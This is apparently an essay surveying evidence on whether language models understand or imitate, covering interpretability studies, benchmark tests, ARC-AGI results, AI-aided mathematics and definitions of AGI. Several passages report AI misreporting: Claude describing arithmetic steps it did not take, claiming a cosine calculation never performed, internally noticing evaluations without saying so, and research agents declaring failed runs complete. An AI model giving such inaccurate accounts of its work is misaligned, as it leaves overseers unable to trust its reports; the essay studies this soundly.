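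In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board. They present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The result refutes the idea that a network trained on sequences of symbols can only store surface patterns. It doesn't show that such a network could learn what a coconut is, because the list of moves in Othello fully determines the position, while a sentence about a coconut leaves out almost everything about coconuts. The models also had a limited grasp of the game. After the largest training runs, they almost never made an illegal move when predicting one step ahead, but their error rate rose to roughly 3–6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

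Researchers also dispute how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by researchers in a training programme under Nanda, concluded that the network applies a large number of rules of thumb, each covering a few squares. One rule, roughly, is that if someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network treats B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The report also identified hundreds of neurons that each responded to a few patterns of discs that make a particular move legal.

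Readers who see this as proof of mere pattern-matching may be expecting too much of an algorithm. As commenters on the report pointed out, even a tidy program for checking legal moves does a long series of local checks when it runs. Following a game move by move can take 60 steps in sequence, but this network has only eight layers, so applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do. The rules also produce an accurate representation of the board, which the network then uses. Some networks go beyond rules about the present position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them.

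Board games are very different from conversation, so Anthropic took an important step by studying one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a replacement model that approximates the original but is made of "features", units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer for a given prompt, then tested the trace by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

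Researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the new line made sense and ended in "green", although it no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word in this way made the line end with it 70% of the time. The model was trained to predict the next token, but it had still prepared for a word several tokens away.

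The same methods can show whether an answer is memorised. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the whole sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found a direct shortcut and the two-step route operating together. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model was using the intermediate step.

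Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude's account of how it does arithmetic can differ from what it actually does. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates a total of about 92 along one path and, along another, looks up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. It then combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how people explain addition in its training text. In a worse case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

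Lindsey and colleagues based these findings on the minority of cases where their method worked. They got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found planned words in only about half of the poems. Their replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and a person needs several hours to work out how the model handles a prompt of a few dozen words. The experiments show that a commercial language model sometimes plans ahead and sometimes reasons in steps, but they can't show how often it does either.

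In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, a method that turns the numbers inside a model into a paragraph of English and then back into numbers, so that researchers can check how much the paragraph preserved. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, these descriptions show Claude registering that it is being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, against under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Claude mentions this far less often in its answers, so its internal state reflects something about its situation that its text leaves out. However, the descriptions are also generated text, so they need to be checked by intervention, as in the rhyme experiments.

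A July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, borrows the most from the vocabulary of psychology. In the summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers report that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. The finding is evidence about how Claude organises the information it can use and report, but it leaves open whether Claude experiences anything.

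### When small changes break the answer

Most evidence for imitation comes from tests in which a model answers a question correctly but fails on a version that a person would find no harder. Bender and Koller cite the early case of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, it fell to the level of guessing, because it had been relying on words that happened to go with the right answers.

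Researchers at Apple applied the idea to later models in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning school mathematics problems into templates and generating new versions with other names and numbers. Scores differed from version to version, and they fell when the numbers changed. In a harder test, the researchers added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. All the models did substantially worse on problems of this kind. Details in school problems usually matter, so a hurried pupil might subtract the five too, but a reader who pictured the kiwis would still count the smaller ones.

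*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple's best-known test, gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but almost never solved stacks of around ten discs, even when the prompt included the solution method. The researchers concluded that the models' long chains of thought did not amount to general reasoning.

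In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the test's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also noted that the models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves with 15 discs, more than they could output. When asked for a short program to print the moves, the models wrote one. A Spanish team then repeated parts of the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). With the impossible puzzles removed, the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves, even when they could work in stages.

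So the river-crossing result was a mistake in the test, and the Hanoi result was partly real. It shows that the models of 2025 made slips when carrying out a long procedure by hand. People do too, and a slip at move 200 would not show that a person had misunderstood the rules. For a buyer, the result is a warning about reliability, but a tool for running code largely removes the problem.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes failures like these as "jagged intelligence" in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). As Morris also noted, a chatbot may solve an advanced problem and fail an elementary one. Mitchell also describes a test in which GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier problems or their solutions.

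Mitchell wrote in June 2026 that these failures had not gone away as the systems improved. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who in autumn 2025 called the models' weak generalisation "a very fundamental thing". The measured drops in score, though, come from models of 2025 or earlier. Current models help to solve open problems in mathematics. The kiwi problem has also been on the web long enough that they could have trained on it, so solving it now proves little. It is reasonable to believe that abilities are still uneven, but the old score drops can't be assumed to describe the models of late 2026. A current figure would require new problems and variations of them, both kept off the web until the test is over.

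### How the two sides put it now

On 25 March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who led the "Sparks" paper, on whether LLMs understand or only mimic their training data. As the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) reports, Bender argued that a chatbot makes sense only because its users make sense of it. She described LLM understanding as an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence, including open access to the training data. Without that access, she said, a good answer may show only how closely a system models text it was trained on.

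She is right to demand the data, because nobody can rule out memorisation without knowing what a model trained on. The Othello experiment is persuasive because its designers controlled every game in the training set. Companies rarely let outsiders examine a commercial model's training data.

Bubeck argued that benchmarks do not show understanding. He said that people can judge it only by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go, and that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". Bender, Gebru and colleagues had used almost the same phrase about coherence in 2021, to warn that readers see meaning that isn't there. Both sides agree that the impression of understanding depends heavily on the observer, but Bender distrusts it for that reason, while Bubeck considers it the best test available. Bubeck concluded that LLMs are both parrot and spark, with the balance between the two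 shifting. This is a more modest claim than saying that they understand, but it is hard to refute because he named no result that would move the balance back.

Mitchell's position lies between theirs. She accepts that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social world, and that LLMs have learned to do impressive things with it. But she thinks people learn differently, because they have bodies, seek out information, act on the world and care about the results. From the models' bizarre errors she concludes that whatever world models they have "are not like ours". The errors support that conclusion well, but they don't show that LLMs have no world models at all, and her wording leaves open that they have some.

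She would like AI researchers to test models the way psychologists test babies and animals, with control experiments that rule out other explanations for a success. She mentions an image classifier that appeared to recognise malignant skin lesions but had partly learned to spot rulers, which doctors tended to place beside the malignant ones. It would have scored well on similar photographs but worse on photographs without rulers.

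### What a look inside can settle

Researchers can settle how a model reached a particular answer by finding an intermediate step inside it, changing that step and seeing whether the answer changes too, as they did when they swapped Texas for California. A successful swap is strong evidence that the model used the step. Finding no step, as with Claude's cosine answer, is weaker evidence that there was none, because the researchers' methods capture only part of what the model computes.

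Interpretability research can't settle Searle's question. He would accept every result about the Othello board and the planned rhyme, and reply that the program is still moving symbols around by rule. People who think understanding means having the right internal organisation will see the same results as evidence of understanding. No experiment on the model can decide between them, because they disagree about what "understanding" means.

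Calling a system's behavior imitation also doesn't tell us how far its abilities extend, because a method learned by imitation can transfer to problems that nobody prepared the system for. Claude learned addition from text that people wrote, and its method, which combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits, looks like a trick. Yet Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation. The journal *Polymer* numbered its volumes so that volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model used the feature to predict that year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

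A real internal model doesn't guarantee success either. When Li and colleagues trained their network on about 100,000 championship games instead of millions of random ones, it still represented the board, but it chose an illegal move about 5% of the time. Testing a chatbot on problems unlike any it trained on is therefore a better way to predict what it will do next year than deciding whether it understands or only imitates.

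## Testing on problems the system has not met

If a chatbot only automates tasks that people already know how to do, it should fail at new ones. This is hard to check, because test designers need to know what the system was trained on, and outsiders rarely do. Researchers have tried to get around this by using invented puzzles, unsolved mathematical questions and, recently, research projects whose results were still unpublished.

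### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high score at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because with enough built-in knowledge or practice a program can reach almost any level at Go and still be useless at a game it has not practised. When a person plays good chess, we can infer that the person is intelligent, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We cannot infer the same of Deep Blue, because its engineers did the learning. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, therefore agreed with the critics McCorduck had complained about that the chess program was not thinking, since the intelligence belonged to the people who wrote it.

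François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In the formal version, an intelligent system produces "skill programs", and a network that has finished training on one game is only a skill program. By that reading, a chatbot with fixed weights counts as intelligent only so far as it can learn something new while people are using it.

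Chollet takes human abilities as his range of tasks and treats generality as a matter of degree. People are specialised too. For example, they are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but very bad at finding the longest.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet offered his definition as a useful one, not as the only correct one. He also granted that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done. A firm that needs contracts drafted has no reason to care how much practice the system had, unless next year's contracts will be of a kind that nobody has drafted before.

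### Puzzles made from coloured grids

Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols and assume only knowledge that psychologists think infants have, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet wrote in 2019 that such a test would be unfair if a system had more built-in knowledge than people do. LLMs do have more, but his foundation tests them anyway, arguing that outside knowledge does not help with these puzzles.

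The test remained hard for AI systems for about five years. According to the foundation's report on its latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. LLMs that had only been pre-trained did badly regardless of size. Scores rose once systems could adapt during the test. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 improved by writing out long chains of reasoning.

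ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a top competition score of 24% and identified a common method, the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution to a single puzzle.

### How test problems get into training

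By early 2026, commercial models were improving quickly on these puzzles, and the foundation had begun to doubt that the puzzles were still new to the models.

A test leaks most simply when its answers end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects, and in each one a model has to repair a reported bug so that the project's tests pass. The projects' programmers had fixed all these bugs before the benchmark existed, and anyone can read their fixes on the web. A developer who trains a model on public code will probably collect some of these fixes unintentionally. A high score can therefore reflect both skill at repairing software and memory of particular repairs.

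The ARC team kept its scoring puzzles secret, which prevents models from copying the answers. But a developer can still have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The secret puzzles then closely resemble ones the model has trained on. The team believes this happened with both early versions of the test, by design or by accident. Its evidence is the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's own colour code. The model had clearly trained on ARC material, although that alone does not show that Google was aiming at the test.

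### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The designers made the private games harder and different in kind so that practising on the public set would help less.

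If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level, with a small bonus allowed for beating the human figure. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The formula penalises blind trial and error, which matters because the best entries in a preview competition had won by exploring as many moves as possible.

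The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but the designers kept only games that at least two of ten testers from the public had finished. The figure for *h* comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

At launch the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A later model, GPT-5.5, got 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Then in September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both, with the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

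| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model chooses which notes to carry forward, and the harness discards its private reasoning after each move. OpenAI had objected to this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that Sol had to work out each game again at every move, and that the harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on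 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter also keeps the reasoning and summarises old material for Astra.

ARC Prize had good reasons for its plain harness. In early tests, a harness written at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Its designers had worked from a few public games, and part of the improvement came from their own understanding of those games. The technology site TNW concluded in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that an assembled system achieved the 99.9% score, while the product on sale is a model.

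That conclusion goes too far. A model's weights cannot play anything without software around them, and the standard harness also determines what the model remembers. The adapter supplies memory but no strategy for any game, and developers can use the same features in their own products. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. So 99.9% is the better measure of whether Astra, as people use it, can learn these games as efficiently as a person. The right scores for comparing Astra with Sol are 62.7% and 7.8%, because both come from the standard harness. Many reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, including TNW's own, as it admitted. The bottom row of the table is odd, because with reasoning turned off there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Much of the adapter's advantage therefore probably comes from how it handles the record of earlier moves.

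With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", on the same day that OpenAI's president welcomed the AGI era. ARC Prize's games are small, respond the same way every time, and have fixed goals, unlike most work. The result shows that Astra learns unfamiliar games in very few moves, but Chollet's definition depends on how much experience a system has had, and outsiders do not know how many similar games Astra practised in training.

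### Problems that nobody had solved

The answer to an open mathematical problem can't be in a system's training data, because nobody knows it yet. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, and for one of them mathematicians have explained in detail what was new in the solution.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that a very common distance becomes 1. It gives about *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent falls slowly toward 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + *ε*</sup> pairs, where *ε* is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified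 the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Their worked example has an *ε* of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is enough to disprove the conjecture because *ε* does not shrink as *n* grows.

The points of Erdős's grid can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. There are many larger number systems of this kind. Each has a degree, roughly the number of independent coordinates its numbers have, which is 2 for the grid. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who reviewed the proof, explained that taking more and more points from any one fixed system only gives Erdős's own bound again. This is the obvious way to try to improve on Erdős, and nothing about it suggests that the choice of system matters.

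The model's new step in this problem was to let the degree grow while keeping the size of the numbers bounded. In a system of degree 2*f*, its construction gives at most *A*<sup>*f*</sup> points and roughly *B*<sup>*f*</sup> pairs at unit distance, with *B* larger than *A*. The number of pairs is therefore about the number of points raised to the power log *B* / log *A*, which is above 1 and stays the same as *f* grows. To keep *B* above *A*, the construction needs an endless supply of growing number systems that do not become too complicated. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had already shown how to get these, and others had used them for coding theory and sphere packing.

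Alon and colleagues disagreed in their comments about how much that step was worth. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He wrote that he had thought of growing the degree, but that this is "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Thomas Bloom thought no one had found the answer sooner because it required a good mathematician who worked on the problem, tried seriously to disprove what Erdős believed, persisted with other number systems and knew the right number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group like the nine could have found the counterexample with similar effort, if anyone had had a reason to bring them together. She also pointed out that a success like this does not show how often AI systems claim proofs that are wrong. Arul Shankar was more impressed and wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

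Timothy Gowers proposed measuring the proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint would be "look for a counterexample", and he thought the whole list would be fairly short. He admitted he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, since he could more easily imagine a machine getting lucky with a construction than having a major new idea.

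These comments are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs only repeat known tasks. The model combined known tools in a way nobody had before, on a problem that many good mathematicians had tried. The comments also suggest that its advantage came more from persistence and broad knowledge than from depth.

The July result has the simplest proof to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so it never sends two points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that came out of work with the company's model Claude Fable. Baez (2026) explained how to check it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map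 sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that the three points land in the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Gowers's relief was brief, as he had predicted in May, when he bet that AI would soon solve problems nobody could explain away as easier than expected. In August a Claude model made progress on how the prime numbers are distributed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function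 that governs how the primes are distributed.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

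The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding, so this does not count as one. They have a case about what mathematics is for, but it does not affect whether the system could solve a problem it had not met. The theorem is true, and nobody had proved it before. Because the proof is so long, nobody can yet pick out which of its ideas were new, as the nine mathematicians did for the unit distance proof. Claude also did not work alone, although Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

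### Research without an answer key

A proof checker can accept 17 million lines that nobody has read, but most research has no such checker. In March, the *ARC-AGI-3* team argued that reasoning models can automate work where they know the field well and get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work without such feedback.

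For their project, CRUX, the researchers used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training set. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and access to the open web. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

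The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although 9 of the 11 researchers who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their first ideas also resembled those of the human authors, but they abandoned those ideas too early, after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six statistics, found no useful signal, and concluded that the model's internals contained none, a conclusion the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

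Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself. In fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not revisit the design.

The test covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way. But the AI reviewer's complaints make it unlikely that prejudice alone explains the low marks. Blind review has problems too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

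The age of the models is a better objection. Opus 4.8 is older than Astra, which did far better than earlier models at ARC-AGI-3. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness and saw nearly all the same failures, but Sol is older than Astra too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still saw a "growing chasm" in November between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Until they do, the result is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but only a reason for caution about those of December.

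When a task has no answer key, an agent's own report is a poor substitute for a checker. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, reports that 641 of 849 failed runs by ten models in Anthropic's Claude Code ended with a message saying the work was complete.

Whether the gap lasts may depend on the AI reviewers. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, much as they already use proof checkers and software tests, and models could then practise open-ended research. The CRUX result cannot show whether the reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would give the same reviewers a mixture of papers that experts had accepted and papers they had rejected.

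## Testing for breadth

Grid games, open mathematical problems and unpublished research projects all test a system on something new, but each covers a small part of what people can do. A claim of general intelligence covers the whole range. To test that claim, people have to decide which tasks to include, how well the system must do them and how many it may fail. People have made these choices differently, so the same model can count as AGI on one scale and fall well short on another.

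### A name for an old ambition

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and other researchers were planning a book on machines with broad abilities. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters AI, so the group wanted a name for the field's original goal. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, they rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" before Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on their mailing list. They settled on it in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in one of their online discussions that he had used it first.

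The name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) distinguished a general machine from programs that do one thing, and it did not imply any particular level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still uses it that way. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), he says that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs) were barely articulate but general. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had arrived, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He argues that language is special because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended set of requests.

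One objection is that people can lose language without losing other abilities. Someone who can no longer speak after brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no clear separation between language and reasoning. Even if he is right, being able to attempt any request is a weak test, because a system that handled every request badly would pass. Breadth is a useful distinction, but a buyer or regulator also needs to know how well the system performs.

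*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2023 Microsoft paper, had a similar gap because it set no pass mark. Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues gave an early version of GPT-4 new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and took its success across such different fields as evidence of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that both sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Without a pass mark, more results of the same kind could not have settled the dispute.

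### Comparing machines with skilled people

Researchers at Google DeepMind supplied pass marks later in 2023, in *Levels of AGI*. They rate a system on depth (how well it performs) and breadth (whether it is narrow or general), and they consider only what it does, not how it does it. Lassiter and Bent give the thresholds:

| Level | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
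| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scale compares a system with people who have the skill. A system that translates contracts at the Competent level matches the median translator, which is much harder than beating the median adult. A narrow system has to reach the threshold only in its own field, so AlphaGo is at level 4 as a narrow system, while a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the chatbots of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI on this scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the plain term "AGI" for the Competent level and describes the models of June 2026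 as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", so the first system to qualify will already be far better than people at many things.

The result depends heavily on what "most" means and which tasks the grader picks. Suppose a model beats the median skilled adult at 70 of 100 tasks. It is Competent if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if "most" means at least nine in ten. A grader who picked more office work and less teaching might find that the same model beats the median at 85. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* criticizes the 2023 paper as vague about the range of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the paper treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead.

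In March 2026 DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed having graders compare AI systems with ordinary people on ten faculties. Huxiu lists these as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The researchers judged that leading models were ahead of most people in mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. They also offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where they thought tests were most lacking. Anyone who announced AGI on this basis in 2026 would have had good measurements for only some of the ten faculties.

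### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many kinds of test and finding which scores rise and fall together. Most clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. The ten in their definition are worth 10 points each.

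| Ability | Examples of what graders check | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos, understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning a trip with constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
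| Storing long-term memories | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Counting people in a picture, solving a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

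Graders score each row by adding up smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. In the question about what other people know, Mary takes a can of mouldy Pringles to the supermarket checkout, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Vision gives 4 points for perception, 3 for generating images and video, 2 for spatial reasoning and 1 for scanning a complex scene. GPT-5 earned 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4.

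GPT-4, which inspired the "Sparks" paper, gets 27 points here, none of them for reasoning on the spot. The two results are compatible because Bubeck and his colleagues looked for success in many subjects, while Hendrycks and colleagues looked for each of the abilities that people use in those subjects. A model can do well in medicine and law through knowledge and fluent writing while lacking some other ability.

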